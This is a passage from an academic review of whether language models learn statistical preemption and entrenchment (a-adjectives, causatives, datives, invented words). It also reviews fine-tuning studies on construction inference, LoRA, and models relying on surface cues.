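"It was cold of him" works because listeners find a sense of "cold" that fits the construction. But English speakers reject some other words even though their ordinary meaning already fits the construction, as in the next three examples. "Mom laughed the baby" could easily mean that she made the baby laugh, just as "Dad boiled the water" means that he made the water boil. "She donated the library the books" describes a transfer to a recipient, which is what the ditransitive means. "The asleep cat" is no harder to understand than "the sleeping cat".

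A model that knew only what these words and constructions mean would accept phrases like "the asleep boy". It also has to learn that people don't say them, and nobody gives it a list. Children are in much the same position, because parents rarely correct grammar. Boyd and Goldberg (2011) point out in *Learning What NOT to Say* that few parents would tell a child to say "the boy that is asleep" instead of "the asleep boy". Some parents do repeat a child's sentence in a corrected form. But according to *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* (2013), adults also reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", and "chuckle" is so rare that nobody is likely to have corrected them on it.

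### Preemption and entrenchment

Learners could get the missing information indirectly, from what people say instead. In preemption, a learner rules out one form because people always use a competing form where the first would have fit. The competitor of "Mom laughed the baby" is "Mom made the baby laugh", a periphrastic causative. In entrenchment, a learner rules out a form because the verb or adjective often appears in other forms, whether or not they compete with it. "The baby laughed" therefore also counts as evidence against "Mom laughed the baby".

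In 2011, Goldberg expressed the strength of preemption as a probability:

P(B | the verb, a context at least as suitable for A)

Here A is the doubtful form and B is its competitor. If speakers chose "made the baby laugh" in 49 of 50 situations that suited "laughed the baby", the value would be 0.98. Corpora don't mark such situations, so researchers usually substitute B's share of all uses of A and B. This leaves out what the speaker wanted to say, which is part of the definition.

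Entrenchment and preemption often predict the same judgments. For example, English speakers find "She disappeared it" worse than "She vanished it". Entrenchment explains this by the many uses of "It disappeared", and preemption by the many uses of "make it disappear", which Boyd and Goldberg found to be ten times as frequent as "make it vanish" in a large corpus of American English.

Entrenchment and preemption make different predictions about frequent verbs in unusual sentences. "Swim" is very common without an object, so entrenchment predicts that "He swam his friends to the mainland" should sound bad, but it sounds fine. Preemption is consistent with this, because "He swam" doesn't express the same idea and so doesn't compete.

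Experiments with people haven't settled whether speakers learn these exclusions through preemption or entrenchment. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), children and adults rated sentences like "Daddy giggled the baby". The ratings of adults and of nine- and ten-year-olds fitted entrenchment, and no age group's ratings fitted preemption. In 2025, Samara and colleagues published five experiments with invented languages. All five supported preemption, and three found no effect of entrenchment.

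### How people treat invented adjectives

"Asleep", "afraid" and "afloat" belong to a small class that linguists call a-adjectives, which generally aren't used before a noun. Each consists of "a-" and a related stem, as in "a-float". "Adult" and "astute" don't divide this way, and "the adult male" is fine. The restriction has a historical cause, since "asleep" comes from the Old English phrase "on sleep" and such phrases don't go before nouns. Most speakers don't know this history, so they must learn the restriction some other way.

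Boyd and Goldberg showed people two cartoon animals with a word under each. One animal moved to a star, and participants said which one. They could say "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". The table shows how often they put the adjective before the noun in two experiments. In one, participants heard no a-adjectives beforehand. In the other, the experimenter first used two invented a-adjectives three times each after the noun, as in "The pig that was ablim moved to the star".

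| Type of adjective | Example | No a-adjectives heard | "The pig that was ablim" heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real a-adjective | asleep | 20% | 14% |
| Other real adjective | sleepy | 78% | 90% |
| Invented a-adjective | ablim | 62% | 24% |
| Other invented adjective | chammy | 88% | 94% |

In the first experiment, people were already somewhat reluctant to say "the ablim pig", though the word was new to them. They seem to have classed it with "asleep" because of how it sounds. Six examples then reduced the rate of such phrasing from 62% to 24%. People were also reluctant to say it with the two invented a-adjectives that the experimenter had not used. The rate was 28% for those two and 20% for the ones they had heard, which was not a significant difference.

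The linguist Charles Yang objected that people may have produced more relative clauses simply because they had heard them ("that was ablim"). But participants in both experiments heard six relative clauses, and the rate for words like "chammy" didn't fall.

A third experiment tested whether people consider why the speaker chose the form. Participants heard "The fox that was ablim and proud of itself", where "proud of itself" can't go before a noun anyway. According to the summary in Goldberg and Boyd (2015), *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, they essentially ignored these examples. Preemption in people therefore involves more than counting forms.

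Yang also searched 4.3 million words of speech to children and found that most a-adjectives never occurred in relative clauses. Goldberg and Boyd agree that the evidence is sparse. They cite findings that children don't know the restriction until they are about ten, by which time they have heard far more than 4.3 million words.

### Ratings that match people's

Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, asked whether a model's judgments of verbs match people's. They gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, pairs such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark", and asked it to rate one of them on a five-point scale. For each verb, they subtracted one rating from the other to measure the model's preference. These preferences correlated with those of adults at 0.92, while the separate ratings correlated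 at 0.90 for the "barked the dog" type and 0.84 for the "made" type.

Ambridge and Blything argue that this makes the model a better theory than any that linguists have written down. To get numerical predictions from preemption, a researcher must first decide what to count, for example whether "She dropped a hint" is a transitive use of "drop" in the relevant sense. The model produces predictions without such decisions.

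The correlation doesn't show what the model learned from, because preemption, entrenchment and a rule based on verb meaning would all rank "roll" above "laugh" in the transitive. The correlation can also be high when a model doesn't distinguish between verbs of the same kind. Suppose that human scores form two clusters of equal size, around +1 for verbs like "roll" and −1 for verbs like "laugh", with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. If a model gave every verb in the first cluster +1 and every verb in the second −1, its scores would have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with the human scores.

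Ambridge and Blything also ran an informal test with three invented verbs, which they defined for the model as ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. They used a related model, davinci-002, because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-002. Its preference for the "made" sentence was about 75 out of 100 for each verb. They take this as evidence that the model used the verbs' meanings.

The test included no verb for which the transitive should be preferred, such as a verb for a way of rolling. A model that generally prefers "made the rabbit ..." to an unfamiliar transitive would give the same answers. The three scores were nearly identical (75.47, 75.64 and 75.49), which looks more like a general preference than a judgment about each verb.

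### Surprisal gaps in fourteen models

The case for preemption would be stronger if a model's judgments were linked to the frequency of the competing form. Guo, Wu and Yiu (May 2026) tried to establish this link with 120 verbs in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*. They tested 80 verbs in the ditransitive against the version with "to", 20 in causatives such as "laughed the baby", and 20 in locatives such as "poured water into the glass", whose doubtful counterpart is "poured the glass with water".

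They wrote five sentence pairs per verb. For "donate", one was "The company donated computers to the school" and "The company donated the school computers". Their measure was

ΔS = S(unconventional form) − S(conventional form)

where S is the average surprisal per word and the conventional form is the one in which the verb occurs more often.

The 14 models were GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA-2 and OLMo models of various sizes, all from 2024 or earlier. For LLaMA-2 7B, the gap was 2.41 bits per word for dative verbs that occur in one form at least 80% of the time, 1.12 for verbs with a weaker preference, and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that occur freely in both forms. Across the 80 dative verbs, the gap correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences between the two forms. The correlation ranged from 0.52 for the smallest Pythia to 0.83 for the largest LLaMA-2.

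Guo and colleagues then compared preemption with entrenchment. They measured entrenchment by a verb's total frequency and preemption by

(f(conventional) + 1) / (f(conventional) + f(unconventional) + 2)

where f is a count from a large text collection. A verb with 98 conventional uses and no unconventional ones scores 0.99. This score predicted a model's gap much better than total frequency did. The partial correlations, each of which holds the other measure constant, were 0.72 and 0.24.

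But the score and the gap measure nearly the same thing. The score compares how often a verb occurs in each form, and the gap compares how probable a model finds each form. Any model that had learned the frequencies would produce the correlation, even if it did not treat one form as evidence against the other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. They answer that the score also predicts human judgments better than total frequency does, but that result does not show how models learn.

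Their comparison of 20 verbs that have a competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that lack one has the same problem. The gap was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second. They counted a verb as having a competitor if one form accounted for at least 60% of its uses, and as lacking one if no form exceeded 45%. The first group therefore has more lopsided frequencies, which produce bigger gaps whatever the mechanism.

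For causatives, the counts don't measure preemption. Guo and colleagues compared transitive with intransitive uses and left out sentences with "made". They therefore treated "the baby laughed" as the competitor of "laughed the baby", but it counts as evidence only under entrenchment, not under preemption.

### Training on altered frequencies

Guo and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 5,000 generated sentences per condition and repeated each run five times. They targeted ten dative verbs with a moderate preference for the version with "to".

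| Fine-tuning sentences | Gap before (bits per word) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional form made three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Unconventional form made three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Ten other verbs, balanced sentences | 0.96 | +0.03 |

They rely most on the difference between +0.73 and −0.29. They argue that if the model merely tracked frequencies, boosting the two forms should have had equal and opposite effects. Preemption predicts that boosting the conventional form should matter more, because an established form suppresses its rival. They concede that the imbalance in GPT-2's original training text could also have caused the difference. Boosting the unconventional form closed the gap less than balanced sentences did, which neither preemption nor simple frequency tracking obviously predicts.

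### Why the gap can mislead

A larger gap need not mean that the model has learned to avoid the unconventional form, as Wang, Shi and Misra argue in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (September 2026). Training on many sentences of the conventional form makes that form more probable, which lowers its surprisal. Because the gap subtracts this surprisal, it grows even if the surprisal of the unconventional form stays the same.

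In this table, the starting gap of 0.94 and the change of +0.73 come from Guo and colleagues, but the surprisals are invented.

| | Conventional form | Unconventional form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.06 | 6.00 | 0.94 |
| After, if only the conventional form became likelier | 4.33 | 6.00 | 1.67 |
| After, if only the unconventional form became less likely | 5.06 | 6.73 | 1.67 |
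| After, if both became likelier | 4.03 | 5.70 | 1.67 |

Only the third row shows preemption. In the last row, the unconventional form has become less surprising to the model, yet the gap still grows by 0.73. Guo and colleagues report only the gap, so their result is compatible with all three outcomes. Reporting the two surprisals separately would show which outcome occurred.

Wang and colleagues also objected that GPT-2 already disfavoured the unconventional forms before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning the model can't show how it acquired those preferences.

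Difference scores are still useful when the training doesn't affect the sentence being subtracted. In the "let alone" test, subtracting the "or" sentence removes the effect of what a model knows about rocks, and nobody had trained the model on that sentence in the meantime. The objection doesn't undermine Ambridge and Blything's correlation either, because it was 0.90 for the doubtful sentences alone.

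### Removing the competitor before training

Wang and colleagues used controlled rearing to find out what the competing form contributes. They trained 115-million-parameter models from scratch on about 26 million words of transcribed conversation between children and caregivers. They reduced "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh", so that a model could pool the evidence from all of a verb's forms.

Wang and colleagues tested six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they made two versions of the training corpus. One left out the verb's periphrastic causatives, such as "make me laugh". The other kept those but left out an equal number of the verb's other uses, such as "he is laughing", so the versions differed in the kind of evidence about the verb but not in its frequency. If periphrastic causatives have a special role in ruling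 out sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary", such sentences should be more probable for the model trained without "make ... laugh". They measured the raw surprisal of these sentences.

They first checked that the preferences of models trained on the full corpus differed by verb. These models assigned a higher probability to "Tommy make Mary laugh" than to "Tommy laugh Mary". The preference was reversed for verbs like "hit" and in between for verbs like "break", which allow both constructions.

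The experiment's results were largely evidence against preemption. When Wang and colleagues removed a verb's periphrastic causatives, the model generally gave the bad transitive a lower probability. They suggest that the model treats the two patterns as related because verbs like "boil" and "move" occur in both. Each "make ... laugh" would then make "laugh Mary" slightly more probable, much as "a few plums" made "a beautiful three days" more probable.

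They looked for the same effect during training by measuring surprisal just before and after each batch of text in which a verb occurred with "make" or a similar verb. The surprisals of the good and bad sentences tended to rise and fall together, whereas preemption predicts that they move apart. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because any batch containing "laugh" may make the word more expected in every context.

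They did find weak preemption when they removed all 7,452 periphrastic causatives, across every verb. The bad transitives became slightly more probable than in a model trained without the same number of other sentences. Removing only the periphrastic causatives of 174 intransitive verbs had nearly the same effect, except for "laugh". This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on breaking the link between the two patterns, because verbs like "boil" still occurred in both. More likely, the model learns something about intransitive verbs as a group.

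The result for single verbs is based on little text. "Laugh" occurs in the periphrastic causative in 99 of its 1,781 uses, and "smile" in only 15 of 724. Removing 15 sentences from a corpus of five million utterances is unlikely to have much effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with inflected words, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction and favored preemption.

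Wang and colleagues' search also counted sentences with "let". "Mom let the baby sleep" doesn't mean that she made the baby sleep, so it doesn't compete with "Mom slept the baby". They acknowledge that not every instance they counted was one where either form would have worked, and that the results might differ with larger models or corpora.

Their measure has a small bias because it averages over the whole sentence, including the ordinary beginning "Tommy laugh". The corpus that kept the competitors lost some ordinary uses of "laugh", which should make "Tommy laugh" slightly less probable there and so look like preemption. This bias favors the effect that they failed to find for single verbs, so it does not explain their null result.

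### Sipping an invented container

Bonial and colleagues asked in June 2026 whether models apply what they have learned to words absent from their training data. They tested seven models, from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.4, the strongest of the seven. Most models were given two sentences and chose the more natural one, with the order reversed on a second trial. For Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama, the researchers counted the sentence with the lower surprisal as the model's choice.

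The coercion experiment compared "Mary drained the bottle", where the container stands for its contents, with the odd reverse, "Mary broke the wine". With real words like these, the models chose the container sentence between 66% and 99% of the time. A model could do this by remembering phrases, so the experimenters also invented nouns and gave each one four sentences of context. In one example, Jim rinsed a "glempkit" under the tap, put it on the stove, corked it and lifted it by the rim, then "sipped the glempkit". In the version it was compared with, the context described a substance called "tropmir", which Jim then "chipped".

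| Model | Real nouns | Invented nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B (surprisal) | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base (surprisal) | 80% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 53% |

Two native speakers chose the container sentence for 94% of the invented items. Bonial and colleagues conclude that larger models interpret coerced nouns as people do. A model guessing on 60 items would usually score between about 37% and 63%, so four of the seven models may have been guessing. The evidence for coercion of invented nouns comes mainly from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B.

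Even those scores show only which sentence a model prefers. The options differ in verb and context, so a model might find "sipped the" more likely than "chipped the" for reasons unrelated to containers. A control would put both nouns after both verbs and compare how much each mismatch lowers the probability. One could also ask the model what Jim swallowed, to find out whether it has reinterpreted the glempkit as its contents.

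### Invented a-adjectives

Bonial and colleagues next adapted Boyd and Goldberg's first experiment, pairing each a-adjective with a near-synonym, such as "asleep" with "sleeping". In another version, they replaced these with invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming". Models chose between "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred". The table shows how often the models preferred the adjective before the noun, alongside Boyd and Goldberg's figures for what people said.

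| | Real a-adjective | Other real adjective | Invented a-adjective | Other invented adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

With real words, all five models avoided "the asleep cat" much as people do. With invented words, the models' difference between the two kinds of adjective shrank to a few points or reversed, while people still showed a 26-point difference.

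With real adjectives, the two models scored by surprisal assigned the relative clause a higher probability in nearly every pair, so they preferred the position before the noun at or near 0% of the time for both kinds of adjective. Bonial and colleagues therefore measured how much more surprisal rose for an a-adjective than for its synonym when the adjective came before the noun. The difference was 2.81 nats for Qwen3-32B and 3.07 for Llama, or about 4.1 and 4.4 bits, so both models have the restriction for real words.

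For invented words, they report only the counts, which went strongly in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B put the a-adjective before the noun 75% of the time and the other adjective 30%, and Llama's figures were 75% and 20%. The control words may explain part of this, because "blelming" looks like a verb form such as "running", which favors the relative clause ("the cat that was blelming"). Boyd and Goldberg's invented controls ended in "-y", which avoids the problem.

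Bonial and colleagues also asked three of the models to sort the invented words into "restricted" and "ordinary" adjectives. All three were right at least 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that models recognize the class but fail to apply the restriction. But every word in the restricted group began with "a", so a model could sort them by that letter alone. Invented words modelled on ordinary adjectives that begin with "a", such as "adult" or "astute", would test whether a model recognizes the class itself.

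The claim in the paper's title that models "do not preempt" goes further than the experiment supports. Preemption requires a competing form that the learner has heard, and the models never saw "the cat that was asneld" before they had to choose. Boyd and Goldberg used the same design to test whether people extend a restriction to new members of a class. They tested preemption in the experiment with six examples, which Bonial and colleagues didn't give to the models. It would be easy to put those examples in one prompt and the "proud of itself" version in another, and see whether a model becomes less willing to accept "the ablim pig" only with the first prompt.

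Earlier work by Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim comes closer to that. They trained models on speech to children and introduced a new verb in one of the two dative forms. Whether the models then used the verb in the other form depended on features of the sentences that introduced it, such as whether the recipient was a pronoun.

### Invented verbs of giving and carrying

The last experiment tested the ditransitive again. Verbs of giving such as "sell" occur in both the ditransitive ("sold her the car") and the "to" version ("sold the car to her"), while verbs of carrying or pulling mostly take the "to" version. "Push the box to me" is fine, but "Push me the box" is odd. Bonial and colleagues invented verbs of both kinds and conveyed their meanings in four sentences. A baker "blesped" a loaf in exchange for two coins, and a conveyor belt "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse. The models then chose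 between "Sarah brulmed her sister the document" and "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister". The table shows how often they chose the ditransitive.

| Model | Real giving | Real carrying | Invented giving | Invented carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 15% | 32.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 10% | 35% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B (surprisal) | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
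| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.5% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base (surprisal) | 25% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 27.5% | 35% | 32.5% |

Among real verbs, every model except DeepSeek accepted the ditransitive more often with verbs of giving than with verbs of carrying. A model that always chose the same letter would also get DeepSeek's four scores of exactly 50%, because each pair appeared in both orders.

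With invented verbs, the difference remained in the two GPT models and mostly disappeared in the others. Even in the GPT models it was small, at nine choices out of 40 for GPT-4o-mini and five for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-32B and Llama's base version chose the ditransitive too rarely for their counts to be much evidence either way.

Because this restriction may follow from meaning, Bonial and colleagues don't classify it as preemption. Carrying something toward a person isn't the same as giving it to them, so verbs of carrying fit the ditransitive less well. On that reading, the experiment tests a semantic constraint, which the GPT models extend to new verbs better than they extend the arbitrary restriction on a-adjectives.

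Bonial and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the evidence that text contains for each inference. A mismatch such as "sipped the glempkit" appears in the text, and the construction indicates how to resolve it. A combination that speakers avoid never appears, so nothing in the text marks it as excluded.

### Which results conflict

Guo and colleagues hold that models learn from the competing form to avoid the excluded one, whereas Wang and colleagues find that the competing form makes the excluded one slightly more probable. They trained different models on different text, but the disagreement comes mainly from how they measured preemption. When Wang and colleagues applied the difference score to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" also seemed to show preemption, even though the surprisal of the bad sentences had fallen. The surprisal of the bad sentences alone is the better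 measure for this question, so the evidence is currently against preemption for single verbs, at least in small models.

Ambridge and Blything's result is compatible with either side, because it describes a finished model's judgments and doesn't show where they came from. It also doesn't conflict with Bonial and colleagues' finding for a-adjectives. Ambridge and Blything's invented verbs had definitions that linked them to "laugh" or "fall", while a word like "asneld" is connected to "asleep" only by its form.

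Bonial and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues' findings agree with their own. They may be right about preemption for single words, but the findings are harder to reconcile for whole classes of words. Wang and colleagues found that evidence from other verbs weakly helps to restrict a given verb, whereas the models that Bonial and colleagues tested didn't extend the restriction on "asleep" to "asneld". One possible reason is that verbs like "laugh", "cry" and "smile" are related in meaning, unlike a-adjectives. The GPT models' partial success with invented carrying verbs fits this explanation.

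## Fine-tuning on inference examples

The models in the previous section had to learn each exclusion from ordinary, unlabeled text. Researchers can also teach a construction directly by fine-tuning a model on sentences paired with statements that do or don't follow from them. Mackintosh and colleagues did this in 2025 with ConTest-NLI, a large set of inference examples on the eight constructions in *Beyond Memorization*. Two small models got better at ordinary instances of the constructions but hardly any better at the lookalikes. The researchers conclude that the models rely on surface cues, which may be right, but a higher score after fine-tuning can have several explanations.

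### Building ConTest-NLI

Each premise comes with three hypotheses. For "The artist filled the gallery with vibrant paintings", one hypothesis follows (the gallery contained vibrant paintings), one contradicts the premise (the gallery had no paintings) and one is neutral (the artist painted in a nearby studio).

Mackintosh and colleagues wrote 8 to 12 templates per construction and varied the clause type, word order and modifiers. They report leaving out the 10,000 most common tokens on the web to expose the models to less familiar vocabulary, but the printed examples include "artist", "filled" and "garden", which must be among them. A language model that the paper doesn't name probably wrote many of the sentences, which may explain the common words. The templates listed in the appendix are writing prompts, and the generation settings include a sampling temperature. Some of the sentences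 are strange, such as "Even getting the robot to succeed was tough, let alone the knapsack".

The size of the collection is also uncertain. The abstract gives 80,000 sentences, which matches a statement that each construction has at least 10,000 examples, but the description of the training and test splits gives 4,000 per construction, or 32,000 in all.

According to the abstract, a "model-in-the-loop filter" made the items challenging. Such a filter usually tests each candidate item on a model and keeps those the model gets wrong. The paper doesn't specify which model the filter used, what counted as hard or how many items it removed.

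One author checked 100 items by hand and found that 99 were real instances of their construction and 94 had the right label. But many were trivial, because entailed hypotheses often repeated the premise almost word for word and contradictions often swapped one word for its opposite. A model can answer these with the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues described in 2019, so the filter can't have removed many easy items.

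### What the tuning changed

The abstract reports accuracy of 88% on natural data and 64% on adversarial data. These are GPT-4o's scores, without any tuning, on the two test sets from *Beyond Memorization*, not on ConTest-NLI. The natural set contains ordinary instances of the constructions, and the adversarial set contains 99 lookalikes such as "I bought the apples fresh". Scivetti and colleagues had measured 58% for GPT-4o on the same lookalikes, so a different prompt or version of the model may account for the six-point difference.

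Mackintosh and colleagues fine-tuned two models with about eight billion parameters each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o was too expensive, so they put three solved examples in its prompt instead.

| Model | Ordinary instances, before | After | Lookalikes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B, tuned | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, three solved examples | 88% | 91% | 64% | 65% |

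The abstract gives the gain as "up to 9%", which is Llama's gain on ordinary instances, but Mistral gained 14 points on them. On the lookalikes, Llama got six more items right and Mistral one more. Llama started at the chance level of 33%, and a net gain of six is convincing only if almost all the changed answers were corrections. Six corrections and no new mistakes would give a p-value of 0.03, but seven corrections and one new mistake would give 0.07.

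The abstract also describes "schematic" patterns, those with few fixed words, as the hardest. The resultative is one of these. But the paper gives no scores for individual constructions, so readers can't check which ones stayed hard. It also claims that training on resultatives didn't help with depictives, but its only evidence is the total score on the lookalikes, which combines depictives with four other kinds. All eight constructions were in the training data, so the lookalikes were the only untrained constructions in the experiment, and scores on them barely improved.

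The paper shows six errors, and only two of them clearly involve a construction's meaning. In one, the model answered "neutral" when asked whether iron that a blacksmith had hammered flat became flat. In the other, it answered "neutral" when asked whether a detective who elbowed his way to the front of a room stayed at the back. Two more depend on single words, "barely" and "without". In another, the expected answer is "contradiction" for the claim that a carpenter who "repeatedly hammered at the stubborn nail" gave up on it, but he could have given up afterwards, so the model's "neutral" is defensible.

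Mackintosh and colleagues take the errors as evidence that the gains came largely from memorising surface patterns. But according to the caption, the errors are on training items, and a model that had memorised those items would get them right.

### How LoRA changes a model

Like Liu and Wu, Mackintosh and colleagues used LoRA, which adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. What this does is easiest to see on a single input vector x, which the tuned layer turns into

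Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

Here r is the rank and α is a constant. Each of the r rows of A measures how far x points in one direction, and the layer adds the matching column of B to its output in proportion to that measurement. With a rank of 1, tuning can therefore link only one input direction to one output direction in each tuned weight matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model unchanged.

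A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Mackintosh and colleagues used rank 16, at which A and B together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. They added A and B only to layers 12 to 20 of Llama's 32, because earlier research had found a mixture of syntax and meaning in the middle layers.

LoRA's low rank can limit what a model learns. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the changes made by full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), RoBERTa reached 44.6% on SNLI, the general inference collection, at rank 1, 60.7% at rank 16 and 66.7% when all its weights could change. These results come from a single run of a small model from 2019. For larger models, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) cites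 evidence that LoRA with a sufficient rank comes close to full tuning on reasoning tasks. So low rank may or may not explain the small gains in ConTest-NLI.

### Why training can settle on a surface cue

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences, each paired with the question of whether the action put the object into a new state. The answer is yes for 500 resultatives like "He hammered the metal flat" and no for 470 sentences without an adjective, like "He carried the metal". The remaining 30 are depictives like "He bought the apples fresh", where the answer is also no. A model that answers yes whenever an adjective follows the object gets 97% right without any grasp of the difference between resultatives and depictives.

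Training lowers the loss, which here is the total surprisal of the right answers. A model that gives yes and no equal probability has a loss of 1 bit per sentence, or 1,000 bits in total. A model that has learned only the adjective cue can assign the right answer a probability of 1 on the 470 sentences without the cue. On the other 530, its loss is lowest when it gives yes a probability of 500/530, or 94%. Its total loss is then 166 bits, 83% less than with equal probabilities, and 124 of those bits come from the 30 depictives.

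Once the model gives every sentence a 0.943 probability of "yes", further training on the cue no longer lowers the loss. Each sentence pushes the model's score for "yes" up or down in proportion to how far its probability is from the right answer. The 500 resultatives each push it up by 0.057 and the 30 depictives each push it down by 0.943, so the two groups cancel out at about 28.3 each. Only a feature that separates the depictives from the resultatives can lower the loss further. The constraint is one such feature, since buying apples can't make them fresh. But if the 30 depictives all contain "buy" or "find", those verbs separate the two groups just as well, and a large model can also memorise 30 sentences.

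Without the 30 exceptions, the adjective cue and the constraint would both fit every sentence, and the data couldn't decide between them. What decides then is how strongly the model already represents each. Take a simple model whose score for "yes" is

score = w₁ · a · x₁ + w₂ · b · x₂

where x₁ is the cue and x₂ the constraint (each +1 or −1), and a and b are the strengths with which the model's vectors represent them. Training adjusts w₁ and w₂, starting from zero. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, each step changes w₁ in proportion to a and w₂ in proportion to b. The cue's contribution to the score, a · w₁, is then to the constraint's as a² is to b². If the vectors represent the cue three times as strongly, it gets nine times the influence, and the model follows the cue whenever the two disagree. A real language model isn't linear, but this is the sense in which training favours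 the feature that needs the least change to the model.

On new sentences with the same mixture of resultatives and depictives, the adjective rule still scores 97%. It would score 50% on an equal mixture and zero on depictives alone.

### The experiments behind the explanation

These experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, so their measurements are out of date. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on sentence classification tasks where a linguistic feature and a surface feature always agreed. In one task, every sentence with the label 1 had a main verb in "-ing" and contained "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features, which showed which one the model had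 used.

Most models passed the initial control tasks, which each involved a single feature, so they could represent the linguistic features. But in the ambiguous tasks, nearly all of them preferred the surface feature. Even the public RoBERTa, the only model that consistently leaned towards linguistic features, often used the surface one.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the two features disagreed. The model trained on a billion words switched to the linguistic feature between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on one million never fully switched. The 30 exceptions in the toy case are 3%, which is more than most of these models needed, but a verb in "-ing" is much easier to detect than an action that could produce a certain state.

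One of the linguistic features was close to a constraint on meaning. In "Sue is eager to sleep", "eager" describes Sue, while in "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly at telling these apart, even when no other feature competed with the distinction.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a model would use. They measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature from the model by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels using the model's representations. Then, in 20 grammatical tasks, they varied the share of counterexamples to the surface cue from zero to 50%. The easier the right feature was to extract relative to the surface cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a correlation of −0.82 for BERT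 and −0.67 for T5. When the right feature was easier to extract, models often used it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to choose a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to training by reward.

They also warn that fine-tuning may not help if the model doesn't already represent the needed feature well enough. This matters for ConTest-NLI, which contains resultatives but no depictives. A small model may barely represent the difference between the two, and if so, training it on more resultatives would not teach it that difference.

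### Surface cues in larger models

Recent experiments show the same result in much larger models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 small arithmetic problems in which the answer always equalled both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. On test items where these rules gave different answers, the tuned model followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%. Stating the intended rule in every training prompt did not make the model follow it reliably. Adding a loss term that penalised the model for fitting the answers when the prompt stated the wrong rule raised accuracy to at least 96%.

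In another of their experiments, the training examples included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. On new cases, the tuned model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. The model might also have followed misleading suggestions before tuning, so the training examples may not account for the whole drop.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can come to rely on a single token. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a date into training texts so that it always appeared with one of two classes. Without the date, the model put 14,003 test texts in the first class and 10,997 in the second. After training with the date tied to the first class, it put 24,686 in the first and 314 in the second.

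Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation based on LoRA's matrices. The total change to a matrix is roughly the sum of the changes from each example. A property that all the examples share contributes the same change every time, so these changes add up, while a complex task contributes many different changes spread over many directions. The largest direction in the total is therefore likely to correspond to the shared property. They prove this under assumptions, including that the property changes the matrix much more strongly than the task does.

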